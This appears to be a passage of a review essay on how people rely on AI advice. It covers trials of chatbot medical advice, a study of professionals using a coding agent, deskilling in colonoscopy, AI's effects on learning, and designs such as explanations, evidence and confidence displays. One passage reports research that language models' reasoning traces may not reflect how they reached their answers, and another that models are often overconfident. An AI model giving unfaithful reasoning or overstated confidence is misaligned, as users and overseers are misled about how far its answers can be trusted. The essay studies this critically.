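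Some evidence suggests that missing information still leads chatbots to make mistakes. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope in study* reports a test of several versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok on patient cases. With the limited information available early in a case, the models tended to jump to conclusions and were wrong 80% of the time. They did well once they had fuller information. No patients took part, but someone who tells a chatbot about only one or two symptoms gives it similarly limited information.

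Laypeople may also have trouble telling better answers from worse ones. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five doctors rated several models' answers to the kinds of questions patients ask. The laypeople rated every model favourably and hardly distinguished between them. The ChatGPT answers that doctors considered more accurate and complete were also harder for laypeople to understand. With so few raters, this is weak evidence, but it would help explain why people in the Oxford trial missed correct suggestions.

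Researchers in China ran a much larger trial, assigning laypeople to use either DeepSeek or a search engine on one of 48 medical scenarios, according to a registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2025). They aimed to recruit 6,360 participants, who answered before and after using their tool, so the data should show how the advice changed their answers. The researchers finished collecting data in July 2025, but the entry contains no results.

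### A notebook that looked finished

An agent can do a whole piece of work for someone who couldn't do it themselves, including many small decisions that they never see.

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company do the same data-science task with GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The participants were data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers, and they had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company and present it in a notebook, a document that combines code, results and explanations.

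Participants were told in the instructions that the data contained no record of who had left, so they had to invent a stand-in for leaving and explain what it could and couldn't show. If someone only pasted in the instructions, the agent typically made a circular model. For example, it might count employees as leaving if they sent few emails and attended few meetings, then use their emails and meetings to predict who would leave. Such a model can be more than 90% accurate without learning anything about who actually resigns, because it only has to reproduce the agent's own definition.

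The researchers classed eight participants as experts and twelve as novices, based on how the participants rated their own experience and skills. The experts included all five data scientists. Some rows in the table leave out participants who hadn't got far enough for the researchers to judge.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Ran all the code and produced example results | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
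| Average score for validity | 59% | 50% |
| Average score for understanding their own work | 51% | 22% |
| Could explain what data their model used | 4 of 7 | 1 of 10 |
| Built a circular model, out of those who built one | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |

Overall, the novices' notebooks were about 15 percentage points more complete than the experts', so a manager who compared the finished notebooks might have preferred the novices' work. But none of the novices who built a circular model noticed the flaw. Two other novices avoided it, apparently without realising it was a risk.

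The clearest example is a senior designer who sent the agent only two messages, one giving the full instructions and asking for a plan, and the other asking whether the result met all the requirements. The notebook was 100% complete, but the designer scored zero for understanding. Another novice, who had agents criticise each other's work, also finished everything and also missed the circular model. These checks could establish that every required part was present, which even a novice can do, but the flaw was in how the parts fitted together.

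All three ways of failing appear in this study, though they look a little different when the user wants work instead of advice. A product manager said he would have given the agent much more guidance if he had known enough to have an opinion, so the agent had to make its own assumptions. Novices who accepted the circular model overrelied on the agent. Others got little benefit from an agent that could have helped them. One designer spent the session asking it questions and built almost nothing, and a software engineer declined to build anything.

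The experts did not do much better. Four of the six who built a model built a circular one without noticing, and three of the eight scored zero for understanding. One of them, a senior data scientist, handed the work to three subagents and ran out of time before reviewing it. The two people who noticed or deliberately avoided the circularity were both data scientists. Catching this mistake seems to have required expertise, but expertise helped only those who used it to question the agent's work.

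Finding mistakes was difficult even without an agent. In a later exercise, the researchers planted errors in another analysis of the same data and had participants review it. Most participants caught the errors they could spot from the text alone, but almost nobody caught those that required comparing a claim with the results. For instance, none of the 20 participants noticed that the text explained what a negative correlation would mean when the actual correlation was −0.005, which is practically zero.

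### Trust and confidence

Participants who trusted the agent more before they started were more confident in their work afterwards (a correlation of 0.68, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). They were also more engaged and more satisfied. But trust had no significant relationship with how complete or valid their notebooks were. The novice who trusted the agent least said she felt uncomfortable asking AI to do what she couldn't do herself, but that she needed to. Her distrust didn't reduce her reliance much, because she had no other way to finish.

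In this group, experts trusted the agent more than novices did, so trust was not simply a sign of ignorance. How people used the agent was a better guide than trust to how well they understood the work. Those who stayed more involved understood it better but completed less of it in the 30 minutes they had, because understanding took time.

### How far a study of 20 people can go

The average understanding scores, 51% and 22%, are far apart, but the experts' scores varied widely. By a rough calculation, the standard error of the difference is about 17 points, so a 29-point gap could plausibly be due to chance. The two groups also produced similar numbers of circular models, which gives little reason to think that expertise made a big difference to the finished product. Ma and colleagues describe their findings as ideas for larger studies to test.

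The time limit probably exaggerated the conflict between finishing the task and understanding it, since the company had given job applicants several days to do the same task without AI. Everyone in the study worked for one technology company, so the novices may have been better than most people at using an agent. The study can show that novices failed to notice a serious flaw in their work, but because no group worked without AI, it cannot show that the agent left them worse off than they would have been alone.

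Most of the researchers worked for Microsoft, which owns the tool, but this is less worrying because the results did not make the tool look good.

### How often people act without a second opinion

Bean and colleagues cite survey evidence that one in six American adults consults a chatbot about health at least once a month. The figure doesn't measure how many act on the answer alone, because some of these people also see a doctor or look the answer up elsewhere, and some are only curious. Ma and colleagues cite an analysis in which 16.8% of workplace ChatGPT use involved tasks outside the person's own occupation. People doing such tasks are the least able to check the result, but a colleague may have checked it for them.

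Researchers know little about what people do after a chatbot gives them health advice. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that studies of whether people follow such advice mostly asked about their intentions rather than observing what they did. In these studies, people said they were less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a doctor's. They might act differently when they can't reach a doctor, such as at night with a sick child.

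Researchers also cannot rely on people to report how closely they supervise AI. Before the data-science task, Ma and colleagues asked participants how involved they usually were when working with an agent, and then rated their involvement during the task. Seven of the twelve novices had claimed more involvement than the researchers observed, and none had claimed less. The task was unfamiliar, so some novices may be more careful in their usual work. Still, surveys that ask people whether they check AI's answers probably overstate how much they check. Surveys by companies that sell chatbots deserve even less weight, since the companies benefit if customers appear enthusiastic and careful.

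Errors that come to light are also a poor measure of how often people rely on AI without checking it. Lawyers who file citations that a chatbot invented have clearly not checked them, but nobody counts the lawyers who caught invented citations before filing, or those whose unchecked citations happened to be real.

Field trials can record what people do. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes one from June and July 2025 that randomly assigned chatbot access across thousands of outpatient visits, but every patient in it was seeing a doctor anyway. To find out how often people act on a chatbot's advice alone, researchers would have to follow people who asked a chatbot, whether or not they went on to see a clinician.

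### When there is no professional to ask

Many people ask a chatbot because they can't get a doctor or can't afford a lawyer. For them, the fair comparison is with a web search or no advice. A chatbot that is much worse than a doctor could still help someone who would do even worse alone.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* notes that online health information is often fragmented and inconsistent, and that search results can put severe or unlikely illnesses first and make people more anxious. A chatbot can combine the information into one answer and adapt it to the person's questions, which ought to make it better than a search engine for someone without training.

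In the Oxford trial, people who mostly used search engines and trusted websites were better at naming conditions than people who used chatbots, and about as good at choosing care. This is the strongest evidence against the argument from access, because it compares chatbots with what people would otherwise use. But the models were from 2024, and the control group could consult the National Health Service's website, which is free and written for British patients in their own language. People who have no such website, or who struggle to find the right search terms, might gain more from a chatbot.

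The German trial comes closer to a comparison with no advice, because participants first decided on their own. Their decisions improved with Ada but not with ChatGPT. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), a review of 19 studies, found that language models working alone chose the right level of care in 57.8% to 76.0% of cases, compared with 47.3% to 62.4% for laypeople. People could therefore make better decisions if they can get the model's best answer and then act on it. Symptom assessment apps ranged from 11.5% to 90.0%, so a layperson who picks one without knowing its record could do much better or much worse than by guessing.

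The harm a mistake does also depends on where the person lives. ChatGPT's tendency to send people to a doctor may be good for someone ten minutes from a free clinic, who loses an afternoon if the visit was unnecessary. Someone who would have to travel for a day and pay for the visit loses far more. If no doctor is available, even accurate advice to see one is no help. Neither trial shows how people with little access to care would fare, because the UK and Germany both have extensive public healthcare and the participants were judging imaginary or other people's illnesses.

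When untrained people use AI to do work, a wrong result is often more harmful than no result. A sick person has to do something, even if it is only to wait, but a company without a data scientist can manage without a model that predicts which employees will leave. Acting on a circular model with a reported accuracy of over 90% could do more damage, because a manager might treat employees differently based on predictions that were never tested against actual resignations.

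## Does relying on advice weaken the ability to judge it?

Relying on advice may weaken the ability to judge it, because judging advice takes skill, people gain and keep a skill by practising it, and people who take advice practise less. For example, a doctor who looks at an AI's marks before reading an X-ray may think hard only when the marks look odd, and so get less practice than a doctor who reads every X-ray unaided. After some years, the doctor who uses the AI may be worse at noticing its mistakes, rely on it more, and practise even less.

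Researchers have tested parts of this argument, but rarely the conclusion. Nearly all the studies measure how well people do a task on their own after a period with AI, not how well they reject wrong advice. The two abilities seem related, because experience helped radiologists resist wrong suggestions in the mammogram experiment. But they aren't the same, since people can check a sudoku they couldn't solve. Evidence that someone got worse at a task therefore doesn't prove that they got worse at judging advice about it, though this is reasonable to infer where checking takes about as much skill as doing.

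Losing a skill also differs from never acquiring it. A radiologist who trained without AI may lose some of their skill, but the hospital can compare their results with earlier ones, and practice may bring the skill back. A trainee who has always worked with AI has no earlier results from working without it, and may not know that anything is missing.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in late 2021. After that, the system came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. The study compared unaided colonoscopies from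 the three months before the AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unaided procedures (226 of 795) before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

The centres also became much busier. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the AI researcher Venet Osmani suggests that doctors might have found fewer adenomas simply because they were tired or hurried. The study has no data on how long they spent inspecting each bowel, as Zhou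 (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, so nobody can check whether they hurried.

Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, less than the 28.4% they had managed earlier without it. AI raises detection by about eight percentage points in randomised trials, so one might have expected about 36%, or about 28% if the AI did not help. Either the doctors had become less careful even with the AI on, or the later patients and the heavier workload lowered detection whether or not it was on. Budzyń and colleagues favour a version of the first explanation. They add that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI if using it has already made the doctors in the unaided group worse at finding adenomas.

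Some of the fall may also be chance. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors, and the men's change was small enough to be random. Rates also tended to fall most at the centres where they started highest. This could be because people who have an unusually good three months usually do worse in the next three, whatever equipment they use.

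Osmani also doubts that doctors averaging nearly 28 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Zhou cites a separate eye-tracking study in which people's eyes travelled less over colonoscopy videos when AI was marking growths. A doctor used to waiting for the marks might search less on days without AI, but could presumably start searching properly again.

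### What happened when the AI was taken away

A Norwegian trial fits the idea that the doctors had changed a habit. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). The table gives the share of procedures in which they found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least 5 mm across.

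| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers accounted for differences between individual doctors, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary, because the Polish doctors' unaided detection fell while they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it.

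The trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall of about five percentage points. The AI made no significant difference to them while it was on, so they may never have relied on it much. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The trial also excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, and doctors might miss more of those without missing more of the larger ones. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

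Even a temporary habit can do harm, because hospitals that buy an AI system usually leave it on. Searching less while the AI was running could explain why the breast-screening readers missed cancers that it had failed to mark, even if they had lost no skill.

Some loss of unaided skill may also be acceptable. In a letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who leave part of a task to a reliable tool can give more attention to the rest, such as making sure they have viewed the whole bowel. They consider this reliance dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is unavailable or wrong.

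### Learning with AI and being tested without it

The evidence on acquiring a skill is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign learners to work with or without AI and then test everyone without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several such experiments. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of about 1,000 high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Those students did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse in the exam that followed. Barcaui (2025) gave 120 people a surprise test 45 days after they had studied a subject. Those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied without one.

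Shen and Tamkin (2026) found the same problem among professional software engineers. Those who used AI while learning a programming library scored 17% lower on a later quiz and didn't finish significantly faster. Experienced professionals often have to learn new skills, so the risk of failing to acquire them isn't limited to students.

A likely explanation is what psychologists call desirable difficulties. People often remember more when practice makes them recall things and notice and correct mistakes, even though it feels harder and they do worse at the time. An AI that removes the difficulty can therefore improve a person's work now but reduce what they learn from it.

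But AI can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On an unaided test straight afterwards, students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead.

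Contractor and Reyes then read the students' ChatGPT conversations and compared each type of user with the students who had no AI. The differences below are in standard deviations, so a gain of 0.2 would put an average student ahead of about 58% of the comparison group.

| What students used AI for | Share of AI users | First essay, AI allowed | Test a week later, no AI | Essay a week later, no AI |
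|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with their own work, mainly explanations | 61% | +0.09 | +0.24 | +0.23 |
| Both | 27% | +0.89 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| Doing the work for them, mainly writing | 9% | +1.50 | −0.24 | −0.14 |

Students who had AI do the work handed in by far the best first essays, but a week later they had no advantage left. A teacher who saw only the first essays would have picked the wrong students as the best learners. However, the last row represents only about seven people, and students chose how to use AI, so those who had it write for them may have been less interested in the topic to begin with.

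### What separates help from harm

Experiments that randomly assign how people use AI avoid this problem. Contractor and Reyes found six that steered some learners towards doing more of the thinking themselves while using the same AI tool. In four, those learners did 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations better on later tests. In the other two, the steering made no clear difference.

The mathematics experiment, one of the four, also tested a version of its GPT-4 tutor that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. Students who used this version did better during practice than those with ordinary GPT-4, and their exam results were not detectably worse than those of students without AI. The hints seem to have prevented most of the harm, but they didn't make students better at mathematics than practice without AI did.

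AI can also assess the learner's work instead of doing it. Fan describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues (2026) in which 968 people practised communicating with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures.

How much people improve seems to depend less on how often they ask for help than on how much they do themselves. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants who put more effort into solving puzzles on their own improved more. The number of times they asked the AI for help made no difference once the researchers accounted for effort and initial ability.

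The time people spend matters too. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same 35 minutes, and most students used all of it, so those who wrote less could read more. At home, students can stop once the AI has finished. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examines several years of data from a commercial mathematics platform. According to Fan's summary, after ChatGPT's release students spent less time on the problems ChatGPT could easily solve. Their results fell in supervised tests and rose in unsupervised ones, as one would expect if they were learning less and using AI more. Contractor and Reyes also cite a Chinese study of secondary students, in which those who finished their homework fastest lost the most from using AI. AI users who took as long as classmates without AI did equally well in exams.

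These results fit the argument from practice but don't quite prove it. Fan points out that researchers have randomly assigned the tool and its settings, but never how much thinking students do. One student can copy a hint without thinking, and another can work carefully through a complete solution.

### Where future reviewers come from

Many organisations plan to let AI do routine work and have senior staff catch its errors. Those staff learned to spot errors largely by doing such work when they were junior. If AI does it now, junior staff may not learn the same skill, and the organisation may run short of reviewers as its senior staff leave.

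The damage would appear slowly. Suppose a department has 30 senior reviewers, and each year one retires and is replaced by someone who has just finished ten years of training. Trainees who start in 2026 or later rely on AI so heavily that they finish no better at reviewing than the novice in the earlier example, whose review lowered a system's accuracy from 90% to 81.6%. The existing reviewers are as good as the expert in that example, whose review raised accuracy to 92.1%.

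Nothing changes until 2036, when the first of these trainees qualifies. By 2042, six of the 30 reviewers are novices, and the department's reviews no longer improve on the system. After that, the reviews make decisions worse. If the department notices in 2046 and immediately goes back to the old training, the first properly trained reviewers arrive in 2056, when 20 of the 30 reviewers are novices.

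This is only a calculation, and it assumes the worst about trainees and no progress in AI. A much more accurate system would need less correction. Nobody has measured whether a shortage of reviewers is developing. As Fan explains, AI companies can observe millions of conversations but not what users can do afterwards without AI, while the experiments that test this have at most about a thousand participants.

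The little evidence comparing junior and senior professionals is mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues (2026) in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps the seniors knew enough to learn from the AI's drafts. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI detection did better in their later colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally, but the study used past records of only six doctors.

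Organisations may also train fewer people. Fan cites early studies in which companies that adopted AI hired fewer junior staff. This could reduce the number of reviewers even if AI made each trainee better.

Managers can't judge how training is going from finished work, as the novices' notebooks in the study by Ma and colleagues showed. Learners' own opinions may not help much either. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who had no AI thought it would have raised their scores a week later by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the actual effect.

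Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure doctors' performance with and without AI, and schedule regular practice with it switched off. These measurements would show whether doctors can still do the task, but not whether they can catch the AI's mistakes.

Glickenstein (2026), in *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI*, proposes directly testing students' ability to judge proofs. Graduate students would receive a flawed proof and have to find the first serious gap or the missing assumption that would repair it. He would normally keep AI out of timed qualifying exams, because a student who can produce a correct proof with AI may not be able to tell it from an incorrect one. Hospitals could similarly give trainees both right and wrong recommendations and record which ones they reject. Glickenstein reports no results, so it remains unknown whether such exams would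 produce better reviewers.

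## Which designs help people tell good advice from bad?

Designers can change what a system shows its users much faster than hospitals can train better reviewers. To test whether a change helps users tell good advice from bad, researchers can compare how often users accept right advice with how often they accept wrong advice. Suppose users accept 90% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, a gap of 30 percentage points. If a warning label lowers these figures to 70% and 40%, users catch more errors but also reject more good advice. The gap is still 30 points, so the label has not made them better at telling the two apart.

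### What MYCIN's explanations showed

The oldest design is to have the program explain itself. When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY instead of answering, and could then ask HOW the program had established a fact. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, explains that during a consultation the program built a tree of its goals and recorded which rules it had tried for each goal and whether they had succeeded. It answered WHY by moving up the tree from the question to the goal it served, and HOW by moving down to the rules or answers behind the fact.

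In one transcript, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program displays RULE037, which it is using to work out the organism's category. Three of the rule's conditions are already met, including that the organism is gram-negative and rod-shaped. Under the rule, if the patient caught the infection outside hospital, there is then strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) for a particular family of bacteria. The doctor later asks HOW the program established that the organism is gram-negative, and it displays "You said so" with the number of the question.

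A doctor who had mistyped the stain result could find the mistake this way. But the trace doesn't show whether RULE037 is correct or whether 0.8 is a sensible weight, so it helps much more with errors in the data than with errors in the system's medical knowledge.

*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes how Clancey met this limit when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. One rule says not to prescribe tetracycline to a child under eight. The reason is that the drug builds up in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, but the program contained only the rule, so a student could not get the reason by repeating the WHY command. A doctor who knew the reason might sensibly break the rule for a child who would otherwise die, but the rule alone gives no basis for that exception.

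Specialists supplied Mycin's rules, but the program did not include the reasons for them. Clancey later recalled labelling his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", and wrote that "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been more accurate. He found that even doctors often couldn't explain why the rules they followed were right.

Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) built a prototype that reasoned with causal rules and adapted its explanations to the user. A causal explanation gives a doctor more to check, such as whether tetracycline blackens teeth, but a user who can't check the explanation has to take it on trust too.

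MYCIN's trace at least recorded the steps the program had taken, which a language model's stated reasons may not do. Some models generate a reasoning trace, a long passage of working, before they answer, and any model can generate an explanation afterwards. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite research showing that these traces do not always reflect how the model reached its answer, and that the correctness of a trace is only loosely related to the correctness of the answer.

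Users seem unable to tell the trace that preceded an AI's answer from an explanation written afterwards. Palod and colleagues asked people whether an explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes 83% of the time when a different model had written the explanation after the answer, but only 56.5% of the time when they saw the actual trace.

### Explanations that let the user check the answer

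*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the user verify the recommendation. For a single decision, Fok and Weld think it matters much less whether the explanation describes the system's real reasoning.

The main example is a program that determines whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. If the program only outputs "yes", the user has to trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the path, the user can check whether the line crosses a wall, which is much quicker than finding a route. The user doesn't need to know how the program found the path. This check can confirm that a path exists, but it can't show that there is none. If the line crosses a wall, another path may still exist, so the user still has to solve the maze.

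Fok and Weld give the example of a program that judges whether a film review is positive and highlights the words that influenced it most. The program wrongly classes one review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The user can discover the mistake only by reading the rest of the review, which is the work the program was meant to save. Highlighting does help with some other questions. If someone asks where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source that gives his birthplace as Ulm is enough to confirm the answer.

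Fok and Weld collected 29 results from earlier experiments and checked when people working with an AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. In five cases, they judged that the explanations let people verify the AI's answer, and the combination outperformed both in all five. In the other 24, it did so only three times, and in those three it also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld made these judgments after the results were known, and five successes are few.

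If the argument is right, good verification could help even the novice reviewer from the earlier formula, whose review lowered a system's accuracy from 90% to 81.6%. A novice who could verify every answer would reject only wrong advice, and would raise accuracy to 93% even if they found the right replacement only 30% of the time. But they would still need to know what a valid answer looks like, just as anyone checking a path through a maze has to know that it can't cross walls. For some questions, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, nobody can verify the answer at the time of the decision.

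Explanations can also help people justify a decision to others. Bank staff interviewed for *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) needed reasons to give customers whom an automated system had refused a loan. Microsoft's design guidance, *Verification-focused explanations*, recommends the maze type of explanation, which helps users check advice, to reduce overreliance. It warns that such measures can backfire and advises designers to test them with real users.

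### Evidence compared with explanations

Three experiments from 2026 test whether people judge AI answers better when they can see evidence or when they read an explanation.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 Americans answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three passages that best matched the answer, and a third read an explanation by a language model. Their overall accuracy was 85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8% respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant.

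These averages don't show the large difference in how often people accepted wrong answers. Calculated from the published figures, the acceptance rate for wrong answers was about 26% with the full article, 19% with the passages and 60% with the explanation. People who read explanations did well overall because they accepted nearly all the answers, and most were right.

The comparison puts explanations at some disadvantage because the researchers instructed the language model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, though it sometimes argued against them anyway. They told participants, however, that a different AI would explain whether it thought the answer was correct. A model instructed to look for mistakes might have helped more. Still, many products generate explanations in much the same way, by justifying an answer the system has already given.

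In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested explanations alongside evidence. They asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites, half of them wrong. Everyone could open two documents the AI had used. One group also read the AI's reasons for its verdict, another read the reasons for its level of certainty, and the third got no explanation. People could use the AI's verdict or do more research.

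The explanations didn't significantly change how often people accepted right or wrong verdicts. But they did reduce the share of people who opened all the documents, from 83% to between 55% and 57%. Every group could see evidence, so the experiment can't show how much worse people would have done without it.

Palod and colleagues tested the opposite situation, in which people had no evidence and could not easily check the answer. They gave 125 people with a high-school education difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. One group of 25 saw only the answers. The other four groups of 25 each saw one addition: a reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an explanation arguing for the answer, or an explanation arguing both for and against it.

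The table gives the share of AI answers that people accepted in each experiment. The first three rows are estimates, and rounding accounts for small discrepancies in the gaps.

| Task | What people saw besides the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking facts from an article | Full article | 91% | 26% | 65 |
| | Three passages | 84% | 19% | 65 |
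| | Explanation | 98% | 60% | 39 |
| Fact-checking claims | Evidence | 73% | 36% | 37 |
| | Evidence and reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 37 |
| | Evidence and reasons for the certainty | 71% | 32% | 39 |
| Exam problems | Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 |
| | Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 16 |
| | Summary of the reasoning trace | 66% | 51% | 15 |
| | Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 21 |
| | Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 |

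The experiments' tasks differ too much to compare gaps between them, but the comparisons within each experiment mostly support Fok and Weld. When people checked facts from an article, passages from it produced a much wider gap than an explanation did. On the exam problems, where checking was hard, no explanation helped much. Even the best groups judged only 60% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

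Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this, because the reasoning traces widened the gap between how often people accepted right and wrong answers just as much. People shown the arguments and people shown the traces differed mainly in how readily they accepted answers, right or wrong. Each percentage also rests on only about 100 judgements, so even the increase in the gap from 6 to 21 points could plausibly be chance.

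When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 56% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% of the answers, and 67% of their judgements were correct. This suggests that a trace might help someone who can't follow the mathematics, because a confusing trace may have been a better sign of a wrong answer than a clear trace was of a right one.

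Evidence therefore helps people tell good advice from bad. It can help even people without domain knowledge, provided they only have to compare an answer with a text they understand. It doesn't help them judge whether the text is true. When Warren and colleagues removed the source names, some participants took statistics in a document as a sign that it was reliable.

Reading evidence also takes time. People spent about 46 seconds on each answer with the full article, 33 with the passages and 25 with the explanation. For answers that combined information from several places, such as a list of threats to an animal, people made significantly better judgements with the full article than with the explanation, and the passages fell in between. Passages can leave out something important, and people who saw them also rejected more right answers.

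Evidence helps only if people look at it. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to sources. Their own experiment put two documents on the same screen as the verdict, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. Participants were also being paid to check claims, so ordinary users would probably open fewer.

### Making users answer first

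Some systems hide their recommendation until the user has given an answer. This is meant to make users think about the case before they can copy the recommendation, and to give them their own answer to compare with it.

Comparing their own answer with the system's helps users more or less depending on how much they know. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a system is right 80% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the user's. A user who is right 70% of the time will disagree with the system in 38 cases out of 100, and the system will be right in 24 of those. Disagreement therefore lowers the chance that the system is right from 80% to 63%, which is a good reason to look again. A user who is only guessing will disagree in 50 cases, and the system will be right in 40 of those, which is still 80%, so the user learns nothing about the advice from the disagreement.

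The dermatologists described earlier answered before seeing the advice, yet they changed their minds no more readily for right advice than for wrong advice. The German laypeople who used the symptom app Ada also answered first and did only a little better. People can therefore answer first and still be poor at telling good advice from bad, though the effect of answering first remains unclear from these studies because neither had a comparison group that saw the advice immediately. Palod and colleagues cite a study of several measures against overreliance on language models, in which overreliance fell but people did not rely on the advice more appropriately.

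Answering before seeing the advice probably makes people less willing to accept any advice, good or bad, which helps those who accept too much but harms specialists who already accept too little. It also takes more time and effort, and Fok and Weld note that users may like it less. If people have no relevant knowledge, their first answer is mostly a guess. Answering first may also help trainees by letting them practise making the decision themselves.

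### Showing how confident the system is

A confidence display can help people who know nothing about the subject, because the system sorts the advice for them. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, marks 800 as 95% likely to be right and 200 as 70% likely, and both figures are accurate. Then 760 of the 800 and 140 of the 200 are right. A user who understood none of the recommendations but accepted only the 800 would accept 84% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, a gap of 44 points.

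Showing an AI's certainty helps people tell good advice from bad only if the certainty figures are accurate. Warren and colleagues chose claims on which the AI was right equally often whether its certainty was high or low, so the figures didn't indicate which verdicts were right. People couldn't have known this, and they used the AI's verdict 62.6% of the time when its certainty was high and 46.5% when it was low.

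The AI's stated certainty was also easy to misread. For the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build, the AI's verdict was "False, with 31% certainty". The verdict was correct, since a windmill on a good site can repay that energy within three years. But a reader who took 31% as the probability that the claim was false would conclude that it had a 69% chance of being true, and that the AI should have given the opposite verdict. The figure actually came from a measure of how spread out the model's probabilities were. MYCIN's certainty factors were also easy to mistake for probabilities.

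Palod and colleagues cite an experiment in which confidence scores made people's trust match the AI's accuracy more closely, but did not make their decisions more accurate. People accepted more of the high-confidence advice, but couldn't tell which of two recommendations with the same score was wrong. Palod and colleagues also cite research that found language models are often overconfident, particularly on specialised subjects, where users most need a warning.

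An accurate display therefore helps people tell more reliable groups of recommendations from less reliable ones, but not good recommendations from bad ones within a group. It is inexpensive and needs no expertise, but someone has to check the figures against known answers, which an ordinary user can't do. Rejecting the 200 less certain recommendations in the example also makes sense only if the user has another source of advice that is right more than 70% of the time on those cases.

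### Giving evidence for and against each option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposed that systems should stop recommending an answer and then defending it. Under his alternative, which he calls evaluative AI, the user considers possible answers and the system provides the evidence for and against each, without having to choose one. Some regulators have also preferred lists of options to single recommendations.

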